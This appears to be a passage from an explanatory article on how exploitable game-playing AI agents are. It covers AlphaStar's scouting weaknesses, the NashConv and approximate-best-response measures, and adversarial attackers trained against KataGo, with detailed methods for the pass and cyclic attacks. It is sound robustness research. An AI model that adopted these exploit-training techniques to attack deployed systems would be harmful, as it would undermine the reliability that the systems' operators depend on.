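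Vinyals and colleagues provided some indirect support when they varied the cap on actions in a much simpler league without exploiters. Lower caps made the agents considerably weaker but, surprisingly, higher caps weakened them too. The team tentatively attributed the effect of higher caps to agents refining their unit control instead of learning varied strategies. The normal cap had made no difference to the supervised agent, so the harm from looser caps presumably arose during reinforcement learning.

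If this is right, an agent can neglect harder ways to improve, such as scouting, when an easier one is available. But the explanation is only a guess that fits the result, because the team measured the agents' ratings against a set of test opponents, not how often they scouted or how many strategies they used.

### The dispute over causal reasoning

*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, traces the weakness to how the agent learns. (RL is reinforcement learning, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) A human can reason that doing X would let the opponent do Y, and so choose something else. According to the post, AlphaStar does not represent cause and effect in this way. Instead, if some agent in the league happens to try Y, agents that do X start losing and training changes them. The outcome can resemble reasoning,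 but only for threats that some agent has tried. Covering as many threats as humans consider would take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford. The post concludes that AlphaStar lacks a decent response to strategies that did not evolve in its league, and is poor at rules of the form "if I scout this, I do that".

In one example from the post, AlphaStar had placed its Terran factories so that its new units couldn't get out. Terran players can lift such buildings into the air, but AlphaStar instead destroyed one and began rebuilding it before the units had left. Commenters identified the player as the Mid version of AlphaStar.

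One commenter objected that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could eventually produce, though perhaps only in a much larger network. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. Its network plays at a professional level even without searching ahead, and it can handle positions that weren't in its training. He asked how this differs from the reasoning that AlphaStar supposedly lacks. Another commenter replied that search had helped train the network, so it had also learned from lines of play that never occurred in a game. The first commenter thought search mainly made training more stable, and perhaps also about ten times faster.

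This is a good objection to the claim that such training could never produce this kind of reasoning. It doesn't show that 44 days of league training did produce it, and both sides expect that to take a lot of resources. Calling what AlphaStar's network does reasoning or pattern matching doesn't settle the more important question of how well it copes with situations unlike those it trained on. Searching ahead doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Go programs that search have also lost to strategies their training had not prepared them for.

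Commenters also disputed whether AlphaStar scouted. One thought it was good at seeing attacks coming, but wrote that it never looked at enemy buildings to find out what the opponent would make next, which is what players usually mean by scouting. He withdrew the second claim after watching Oriol Vinyals and Dario "TLO" Wünsch discuss the agent on a StarCraft talk show, where they showed AlphaStar checking for a particular Zerg building and trying unsuccessfully to hide one of its own. But he reported that they also said AlphaStar was definitely worse at scouting than at other things, and that this held back its other strategies.

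This account is second-hand, but Vinyals and Wünsch knew the agent well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. It conflicts with Liu's claim that AlphaStar showed no sign of hiding information, though Liu's own descriptions don't entirely support that claim. He writes that the Terran agent "secretly" built distant bases in games 11 and 14 and gained an advantage from them.

The LessWrong post suggests that the league's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, so the Protoss and Terran agents had never practised against a Zerg player who prepares for a long game. If so, those two agents should do worse against human Zerg players than against others. They did not in Liu's games, where they won 20 of 27 against Zerg players and 23 of 33 against the rest. Against Grandmasters alone, they won 10 of 15 against Zerg players and 6 of 14 against the rest.

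The length of the games fits the claim better. All ten of the Terran agent's wins over Zerg players took at most 1,203 actions, while its five losses took at least 1,407. But the agent did badly in long games against every race, winning only one of the nine in which it took more than 1,400 actions. This may be partly because opponents who fell behind often gave up early, which shortened AlphaStar's wins. The claim is also based mainly on games played in the summer of 2019, before the Final version.

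The post said that AlphaStar practically never beat the top few players. Its author soon corrected this in a comment, because a newer version had won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. He still saw the same weaknesses. In the game it lost, AlphaStar played Terran and made units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, then kept making them even as Serral's later army destroyed them. Another commenter pointed out that a streamer at the same event had won seven of ten games against AlphaStar and seemed to have figured out how to beat it by the end. Neither Serral nor the streamer had his own equipment or time to warm up. AlphaStar could beat a champion despite its poor scouting, but five games are too few to show that it was the better player.

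### Agents built on language models

A language model is trained on text that includes discussion of StarCraft, and it can state inferences in words. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* therefore prompts its agent to describe the enemy's likely strategy before choosing what to build, while ready-made scripts control the units. In one example, five minutes into the game, the agent saw a building that unlocks Roaches, inferred that an early attack might follow, and ordered cannons and Shield Batteries.

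Asking the agent to infer the enemy's strategy was not enough to win, however. The researchers compared two prompts that both asked for this. With the shorter prompt, the agent won no games against the game's built-in opponent at level 5 of 10. With the longer one, which also asked about the agent's own economy and technology and for specific suggestions, it won 50%. The comparison can't show which addition helped.

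A small version of the agent also played humans. It lost all ten games to a professional and all ten to a Grandmaster, won five of ten against a Gold player, and beat a beginner ten times. These games are weak evidence about the value of explicit reasoning, because the researchers had removed the written reasoning from this version to save computing power. Against the built-in opponents, versions like this one mostly mass-produced Stalkers, so their play was about as uniform as AlphaStar's.

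Later projects make scouting easier to carry out. *DSGBench* (2025), a set of strategy games for testing language models, provides scouting as a ready-made command with four variants, so the model only has to decide when to use it. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes a game in which a Protoss agent scouted, found weak points and responded with more soldiers and better upgrades. This is a single selected game, and the paper doesn't compare it with the same agent playing without scouting.

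Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, tested an agent against opponents with different styles. The agent looks up similar moments in five earlier winning games and combines what it finds with new suggestions from a language model. At level 6, its best version won 12 of 40 games. It won one of eight against an opponent that rushed and one of eight against an opponent that timed its attack for a weak moment, but seven of 16 against opponents that built up their economy or made flying units. Like AlphaStar, it seems to have been weakest against early attacks, though the comparison is rough with only eight games per style.

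Predicting what an opponent will do remains difficult even a few seconds ahead. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what a player would see five seconds later. They scored the predicted positions of units and buildings by their distance from the true ones, with a penalty for each object that the model missed or invented. Using the current view as the prediction gave an error of 8.37 for the player's own side and 16.13 for the enemy's. The trained model reduced the error for the player's own side to 3.46 but increased the error for the enemy's to 18.09. Giving the model earlier observations improved its predictions of the enemy only slightly.

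An agent that consulted these predictions nevertheless won 50% of its 20 games at level 7, compared with 20% without them. It also spent much less time unable to make new units because it lacked supplies, so much of the gain probably came from managing its own side better, as many of AlphaStar's wins did.

In *Compiled Agency* (2026), language models write complete StarCraft II programs, which then play without further help from the models. The best program by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, developed against the hardest built-in opponent, won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. The programs that the same model developed against an opponent three levels lower won at most one game in six against the hardest, even though the model could reason explicitly, while writing them, about what an enemy might do. The hardest opponent cheats, so these losses may reflect its strength more than any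 unfamiliar strategy.

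## Measuring how exploitable an agent is

Replays show how AlphaStar lost particular games, but not how often it would have lost to an opponent who set out to find its weaknesses. Exploitability measures this as the gap between the result of perfect play and the agent's result against the opponent best able to beat it. Nobody can compute it for StarCraft II, so DeepMind relied on substitutes, all of which can miss the kind of weakness that AlphaStar's online opponents found.

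### Exploitability and NashConv

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. If both play perfectly, player 1 gets v₁ on average, which is the value of the game, and player 2 gets v₂ = −v₁. Now suppose player 1 always uses the policy π₁ while player 2 may choose any strategy σ. Write u₂(π₁, σ) for player 2's average result. The exploitability of π₁ is

ε(π₁) = max_σ u₂(π₁, σ) − v₂

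The σ that gives the maximum is the best response to π₁.

NashConv adds the exploitabilities of both players' policies:

NashConv(π₁, π₂) = ε(π₁) + ε(π₂)

It is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Some papers, including *StratFormer* (2026), report half of it as the exploitability per player, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two because of the definition alone.

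Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and because the value of the game is 0, the player's exploitability is 0.25 points per game. If both players used this policy, NashConv would be 0.5.

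The value of the game is not always 0. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players can't see each other's marks, perfect play earns the first player about 0.67 points a game, according to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. An opponent who moves first and averages 0.70 has therefore found a weakness worth only 0.03. Usually nobody knows the value so precisely, but NashConv doesn't require it. Since v₁ and v₂ add up to zero, they cancel:

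NashConv(π₁, π₂) = max_σ u₂(π₁, σ) + max_σ u₁(σ, π₂)

This would help in StarCraft II, where nobody knows how often a perfect Terran player would beat a perfect Zerg player.

An agent's average result can be very different from its worst one. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games against 95% of its opponents, and the remaining 5% of opponents use a rush against which it wins only 10%. Its average win rate is

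0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.91

The agent's lowest win rate is 10%, against the rush, and an opponent who knows about the rush can use it in every game. If perfect play would give each side half the wins, this opponent gains 40 percentage points over that, and an even better response may exist. Developers who judge the agent by its average also have little reason to fix the problem, because learning to win half its games against the rush would only raise the average to about 93%.

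### Why nobody can compute it for StarCraft II or Go

An exact calculation of the best response works backwards from the end of the game, where the rules give the result. At each earlier position, it picks the opponent's best action if the opponent is to move, and averages over the agent's action probabilities if the agent is to move. Hidden information makes this harder because the opponent must act the same way in all positions it can't tell apart, and the calculation has to weight those positions by how likely each one is. With or without hidden information, it has to cover every position that could arise.

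*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes calculating exploitability exactly as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. In StarCraft II, AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about three billion years for a single step, and a game has thousands of steps.

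The alternative is to train an opponent. Once the agent's policy is fixed, finding a good response to it is an ordinary single-player learning problem. The fixed agent is the victim, and the agent trained only to beat it is the attacker. The attacker's strategy is one of those over which the maximum in the formula runs, so

u₂(victim, attacker) ≤ max_σ u₂(victim, σ)

Any attacker's win rate therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the attacker wins 70% of its matches in a symmetric game, the victim is exploitable by at least 20 percentage points. If it wins 45%, the victim may be nearly perfect, or the attacker may be poorly trained.

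Even a lower bound on exploitability can reveal serious weaknesses. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) introduced local best response, which finds such a bound with a quick search that looks only a short way ahead. A player who folds every hand loses only the forced bets, which average 0.75 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet). The study found that the bots placed second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition were substantially more exploitable than that. Bots that treated similar cards as identical lost over 3 big blinds a hand to the search. They had done well in the competition because their opponents there weren't looking for these weaknesses.

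### Approximate best response

Local best response needs hand-written knowledge of poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with approximate best response, which uses a learned attacker and works in almost any two-player zero-sum game. The attacker can consult the victim's policy but can't see hidden information, such as the victim's cards. Before each move, it samples possible hidden states according to how likely they are given the victim's policy and actions so far. It searches ahead from these states, using a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are, and plays a move that did well in the search. The results of the search and of the games then train the network.

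In small games, researchers can compare the attacker's result with the exact answer. Against a player who acts at random, the neural-network version reached 94% of the true NashConv in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc poker, which uses a tiny deck.

For a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, the team used three crude strategies whose exploitability they could calculate by hand. The figures are NashConv values in big blinds per game.

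| Victim | Exact | Local best response | Approximate best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Each method missed about a third of the exploitability in one case where the other found nearly all of it. Local best response does well against the player that always calls because its rule of thumb assumes such an opponent. When the true value is unknown, a sensible approach is to run several different attackers and keep the highest result.

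Playing an agent against a nearly perfect opponent doesn't reveal how exploitable it is either. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues tested a nearly perfect strategy against a weak trained agent. The strategy won only 30% of what a best response could have won, because perfect play guards against losses and isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of a program that the team had trained with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. It failed against later versions, though these were still below master strength. Even with search, the finished program could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game, so it had no win to start learning from. An attacker can therefore fail because of the same exploration problem that leaves weaknesses in the victim.

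The method found an exploit in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites the later published results as a 90% win rate against the program without search and 65% when the program examined 800 positions before each move.

Exploitability is a less informative measure of strength in chess and Go than in poker. A strong chess player who always loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, because an opponent can repeat that line in every game. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how much training the attacker needed. In Go, the attacker took significantly longer to find the exploit when the victim used more search, but still found it.

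Learning an approximate best response takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker it takes 150 seconds, while calculating the exact one takes 30 microseconds. The runs in large games used 68 of Google's AI chips for about a day. The approximation is therefore worth using only where the exact calculation is impossible.

### Larger games with hidden information

Researchers can now calculate exploitability exactly for larger games. "Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games" provides software that does this for five games with 6 to 27 million information states, which are situations as one player sees them. The largest game has about 29 billion underlying positions, yet the calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware. The software stores each player's possible sequences of moves instead of the whole game tree and computes payoffs as needed.

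These games are still tiny compared with StarCraft II. Four of the five are played on nine-cell boards, including Abrupt Dark Hex, a connection game in which players can't see each other's pieces and lose their turn if they try an occupied cell. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the 3×3 board as the largest for which its researchers could compute exploitability in a reasonable time.

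For larger games, researchers need other measures. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports exploitability for small games, but for Battleship and no-limit hold'em it compares agents by their average winnings against each other. Training an attacker against an agent gives more direct evidence of exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses an attacker to track how an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker improves during training. The attacker won about 1.0 units a round against an early version and about 0.25 against more advanced ones. The second figure is still a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

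Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, set the attack budget in advance. For each victim, they train ten attackers per seat for 3,000 updates each and test every attacker in 100,000 games. They estimate NashConv by summing the best result from each seat. They warn that such estimates are comparable only between victims attacked with the same budget.

Their results also show why a match between two agents is a poor substitute for measuring exploitability. In Goofspiel, a bidding game played with 13 cards, adding their method to an existing algorithm cut the estimated NashConv from 0.36 to 0.17, though results varied a lot between training runs. Yet head-to-head games showed no difference in win rate. A weakness doesn't affect the score of a match unless the opponent can exploit it.

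### What DeepMind measured instead

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing AlphaStar's training opponents in the simplified setup they also used to test the value of human data. These runs lasted at most 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the steps each league agent trained on in 44 days at the full system's speed.

The main measure in these experiments was an Elo rating, which summarises results against a set of test opponents, here 17 held-out agents with chosen strategies and 40 early members of a full league. On this scale, the game's built-in Elite bot is rated 603. Like an average, an Elo rating hides isolated weaknesses. If an agent played each of the 57 opponents equally often, it could lose every game to one of them, and those losses would make up less than 2% of its games.

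The team therefore also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training. This shows whether an agent forgets how to beat strategies it used to handle.

| Opponents in training | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
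| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play achieved almost as high an Elo rating as the mixture. But the self-play agent typically lost most of its games against at least one of its past versions, a weakness that the ratings alone don't reveal.

The second measure also has limits. Training against all past versions equally gives 69%, close to the best figure, although the resulting agent is far weaker. An agent scores well if it reliably beats its predecessors, even if they were all poor players. If neither the agent nor its predecessors attempted a cannon rush, the measure doesn't test how the agent would respond to one.

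To compare whole leagues, Vinyals and colleagues used relative population performance. Let M be a table of how often each agent in population A beats each agent in population B. Each side chooses a mixture of its agents, p for A and q for B, so that neither side can do better by changing its mixture alone. The measure is A's resulting win rate:

RPP(A, B) = pᵀMq

Suppose each population has two agents, and A's agents win as follows.

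| | Against B's first agent | Against B's second agent |
|---|---|---|
| A's first agent | 80% | 40% |
| A's second agent | 50% | 60% |

If A sends its first agent in 20% of games and its second in 80%, A wins 56% of games whichever agent B sends. B can hold A to 56% by sending its first agent in 40% of games and its second in 60%. The relative population performance of A is therefore 56%. A simple average of the four entries would give 57.5% here, but the two measures can differ much more, because the average includes agents that a sensible player would never send.

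The team used this measure and test Elo to see what the exploiters, the league agents trained to find weaknesses, contribute.

| League | Test Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The full league does much better in both columns. The Elo column is better evidence about the agents that humans would face, because it rates the main agents alone. The percentages describe whole leagues, and each league's result may come from a mixture of all its agents, including specialists that would be easy to beat on their own. A league with exploiters has more kinds of agent available for that mixture, so its percentage could be higher even if its main agents were no harder to exploit. The figure's caption also doesn't identify the population that each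 league played against, so the order of the percentages is more informative than their size.

Relative population performance, which the caption describes as a measure of exploitability, measures it only within the populations compared. If no agent in either population builds spine crawlers in the enemy base, the result doesn't show how vulnerable the agents are to that attack. A newly trained attacker is a stricter test. In *Reinforcement Learning*, league training made little difference once the attacker could train against the finished policy. Attackers succeeded 94% of the time against a league-trained policy, compared with 96% from one side and 91% from the other against agents that had learned independently.

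### The 17 held-out opponents

DeepMind's most direct test against unfamiliar strategies used the 17 held-out agents. The team trained them in a separate league without exploiters and gave each a fixed strategy hand-picked from human games, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. The main agents never trained against the held-out agents, so beating them required some generalisation.

Vinyals and colleagues report in their main text that the main agents did better against the held-out agents as training went on. One of their figures tracks the proportion of 160-game matches in which one side won more than 80 games, but its caption has presumably swapped the two sides. According to the caption, the held-out agents won a growing proportion of these matches, which would mean that AlphaStar was getting worse. That contradicts both the main text and the caption's own description of the rise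 as a sign of robustness.

This is evidence of generalisation, but it has three limits. With a threshold of 80 wins, an agent that barely survives a rush counts the same as one that always stops it. Seventeen strategies is also a very small sample, and people chose them from what humans already played, which AlphaStar's training covered best. Most importantly, the held-out agents did not train against the finished main agents. The cannon rusher had learned its rush against other opponents, and it couldn't adjust where it placed its pylons to how AlphaStar's workers responded. AlphaStar could therefore do well on this test and still lose to cannon rushes online, as it later did.

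Vinyals and colleagues also point out that the main exploiters' performance fell during training, which they take as a sign that the main agents became more robust. Repeated failure against the main agents would support that reading, but the published curve rates every player against the entire league, and a main exploiter only has to beat the main agents. If exploiters became narrower specialists, their ratings would fall even if they beat the main agents as often as before. Their win rate against the current main agents would be better evidence.

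### What ladder games measure

In the online games, Battle.net chose AlphaStar's opponents and maps, so the results don't depend on anyone's choice of test strategies. The opponents were human, and some used attacks that may have been rare in the league. These games are a nearly ideal way to estimate how well AlphaStar does against typical opponents at its level.

Ladder play is a poor way of finding an agent's weaknesses, largely because of the precautions that make it good at estimating strength. The rating calculation assumes that results depend only on the two players' ratings and that one game doesn't affect the next. DeepMind therefore hid AlphaStar's identity and spread the Final agents' games over several accounts, partly to avoid recognition. An opponent who stumbled on a weakness didn't know whose it was and couldn't ask for another game, so the team warned that these conditions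 "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

The small number of games is also a problem. If one opponent in fifty used a certain tactic, the chance that a Final agent would meet none of them among its 30 opponents is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Its rating would then not reflect whether it could beat that tactic.

Ladder results can reveal more about exploitability if the agent plays long enough for people to learn its habits. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, put a fixed agent on the public ladder of Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game that also has fog of war. It played 1,147 rated games in two months and led every weekly ranking. Including a few later games, it beat one of the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and the other 32–18. The first of these players had 256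 games against the same unchanging agent, far more opportunity to learn its habits than any of AlphaStar's opponents had, and still won only 26%. The replays are public, so someone could check whether that share rose with practice. But these were ranked games, which people play to win, not to experiment, and no trained attacker took part.

### A test under repeated play

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) came closer to a proper test in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. The researchers arranged 20 games over three weeks between Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. They told him the program would not adapt to him and left time between games for him to prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win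 and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Another former world champion thought the arrangement put the program at a large disadvantage.

AlphaStar never faced a comparable test. The closest were MaNa's single game against the camera prototype and the exhibition in which a streamer won seven of ten games. Even Niemeijer's result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because it shows what one expert could find in three weeks.

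A good test of AlphaStar would combine human and trained attackers. The human part could follow the Stratego match. Several professionals would play long series against one fixed agent, with access to its replays and a reward for each win. The later games would count most because the players would know the agent by then. The test would also need many games, because a measured win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points after 30 games and about 5 after 400.

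For the trained part, researchers would freeze the same agent and train many attackers against it, some starting from imitation of human play and others from particular strategies, such as cannon rushes with different pylon walls. Every attacker would need the same camera and the same cap on actions as AlphaStar, or it might win through speed alone. Protoss-against-Protoss games on a symmetric map would be the easiest to interpret, because perfect play by both sides would average 50% for each. For Terran against Zerg, the researchers could run attackers on both sides and add the results, as in NashConv. They should publish the win rate at each stage of the attackers' training, since a weakness that takes an hour to find is more serious in practice than one that takes a month.

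AlphaStar was not the best player in the world, so an attacker could beat it just by being better at StarCraft II. To rule this out, researchers could have the attacker play other opponents too, as Wang and colleagues did in Go. If the attacker beats AlphaStar but loses to players whom AlphaStar beats, it has found a specific weakness in AlphaStar.

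## Training an opponent to find weaknesses: the attacks on Go programs

In 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues trained opponents to find weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program by the computer scientist David Wu and the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. They produced two opponents that beat it almost every time, although a novice could beat either of them. Nobody has published a similar test of AlphaStar.

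### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

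KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search tries sequences of moves, using the network to choose which ones to follow and to judge the positions they lead to. Each position it examines counts as a visit. KataGo trained by self-play, and its network learned to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games.

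Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search. With more than 128 visits per move it is stronger than any human, and with 512 it is rated over 600 points above the world's top player.

### How the attackers learned

The researchers froze KataGo and had the attacker play against it. They trained the attacker only on positions where the attacker was to move, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

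The attacker also consisted of a network and a search, but its search predicted the opponent's replies differently. In self-play, a program predicts those replies with its own network, which works because the opponent is a copy. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A search that assumes sensible replies will reject a trap that works only if the opponent ignores it. But if KataGo's network ignores the trap nine times in ten, the attacker's search will find that it usually works.

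These predictions were accurate for KataGo without search, but when KataGo searches, it sometimes finds a better move than its network suggests. The team also tried running KataGo's search inside the attacker's search. This predicted the replies much better but multiplied the computation by the number of KataGo's visits, so they mostly used the network's predictions alone.

Wang and colleagues could show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they did not allow themselves to use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. Because they couldn't use the weights, they had to start the attacker's network from random weights instead of a copy of KataGo's. They saw this as an advantage because a random start encourages exploration and makes the attacker less likely to become merely a stronger Go player.

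A random player loses every game to KataGo, however, so the attacker at first had no wins to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suspected the same problem in chess. KataGo's training method helped because it also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game, which an attacker can learn from games it loses. The team also started the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to the next version whenever the attacker won more than half its games. Once the stronger of the two attackers could beat the final version of KataGo playing without search, the team raised KataGo's visits in stages, roughly doubling them each time, up to 131,072 per move.

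Training KataGo took at least 15,881 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre chip. The first attacker needed about 20 V100 days, or 0.13% as much, and the second needed 2,223, just under 14%. Most of the second attacker's computing went to running KataGo's own search in the later stages. That attacker played only about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and its network takes about a fiftieth as much computation to run as KataGo's. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. This is a lot of computing for a hobbyist, but it is far less than KataGo used, so longer training cannot explain the attacker's wins.

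### The pass attack

The first attacker takes one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo. It puts a few stones in KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture them, and then passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game, and the attacker wins on points.

The attacker wins because of how computers score the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area counts for a player only if all the stones around it are that player's. The attacker's corner meets this condition, but KataGo's much larger area also borders the attacker's stray stones, so it counts for nobody. KataGo's version of the rules removes stray stones before scoring only if they could not survive even with no further defence from KataGo.

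Some Go players objected that this was not a real defeat. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would have won easily under that custom.

The researchers replied that KataGo had lost under the rules it was set to use, with its options for human-style play switched off. KataGo receives the rules as an input, and it had trained under this set at least as often as under any other. Wu estimated that games under these rules made up between a few percent and 20% of the training data, depending on which minor rule differences are ignored. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), published by FAR AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley that took part in the work, adds that KataGo has no built-in notion of how humans play, so any success under human rules is partly luck.

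The reply gives convincing evidence that KataGo made a mistake. In 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it estimated that it had a more than 99.5% chance of winning and would win by about 135 points, when a pass by its opponent would make it lose by about 86. The attacker's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to judge such positions.

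But the objectors were right that the attack is weak evidence about KataGo as people normally use it. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but it hardly ever worked when KataGo used 16 visits and never worked at 32 or more. A hand-written rule against passing too early also stopped it completely and barely affected KataGo's normal strength.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the version of KataGo with this rule. The attacker found a different weakness, which did not depend on the scoring.

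The attacker, playing white, has a small cluster of stones in one quarter of the board. KataGo, playing black, surrounds the cluster with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then slowly builds a wall around the outside of the ring, trapping it between white stones on both sides. If the ring has no eyes and can't break out or capture any of those stones, White can fill its remaining liberties and capture the whole ring. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring, but it rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere.

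Kellin Pelrine, the project's Go expert, analyzed one such game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% within the first ten moves because the attacker opened badly. The attacker started the inner cluster at move 20 and began to encircle the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have rescued the ring with moves that Pelrine thinks even a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often one move before.

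The attacker gives up most of the board to set this up, so its games are rarely close. *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games on the project's website, includes six wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, by margins of 89.5 to 167.5 points, and two losses, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

### Why a ring fools the network

Wu gave an explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer information mostly moves from a point on the board to its neighbours. Such a network could count liberties simply by having each stone add its own liberties to the total from the stone on one side and pass the sum to the stone on the other. This works for a line of stones, even a branching one, but in a ring the total can return to where it started and go round again. A ring with four liberties might then count as having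 eight or twelve, and look much safer than it is.

The post's author doubted that this fully explained the error, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu answered that KataGo handles such positions well unless there is a large ring, in which case it consistently fails. When he edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner cluster surrounded, the error disappeared. Wang and colleagues found the same with even smaller edits. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. This edit alters the score by at most a point and leaves the best moves the same, but KataGo's evaluation changes dramatically.

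Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea, which also covers why training did not correct the error. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A counting method that fails only on these rings is therefore penalized very little in training, and a correct method is harder to learn. Self-play probably made the problem worse. Both copies of KataGo rate a ring as safe, so neither is likely to attack one, and the mistake is seldom punished.

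The experiments with edited positions are good evidence that the ring causes the error, but they don't show that KataGo counts liberties in the way Wu describes. A later program with a different kind of network was also vulnerable, so the rarity of rings in training probably helps explain the error in more programs than the counting method does.

### Win rates and the effect of search

In the 2022 workshop paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported win rates above 80% against KataGo when it used enough search to be nearly superhuman. By 2023, the cyclic attacker was beating KataGo at much stronger settings, and they had replaced "Professional-Level" in the title with "Superhuman". The attacker used 600 visits per move in all the games below.

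| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, but the attacker clearly won more than half the time. Ten million visits per move is about 17,000 times as many as the attacker used, and takes over an hour on a good home computer.

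More search does help KataGo. Pelrine took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found its last chance to win in each. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. But those games were against an earlier version of the attacker. When KataGo searched more, the finished attacker won with deeper traps, in which KataGo made the decisive mistake about eight moves before the capture instead of about six. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost to this attacker with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

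This makes sense because looking further ahead corrects the network's error only if the search reaches the capture, or comes close enough for the network to evaluate the position correctly. Until then, the search relies on the network's mistaken rating of the ring as safe.

### Other programs and human players

The team also tested the cyclic attacker on two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4%) against ELF OpenGo, even though it used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the attacker loses to novices, so its wins show that both programs share KataGo's weakness.

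Pelrine did much better than the attacker. He studied its games until he could carry out the attack without a computer's help, then beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the project. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several top programs, including the Chinese program Fine Art.

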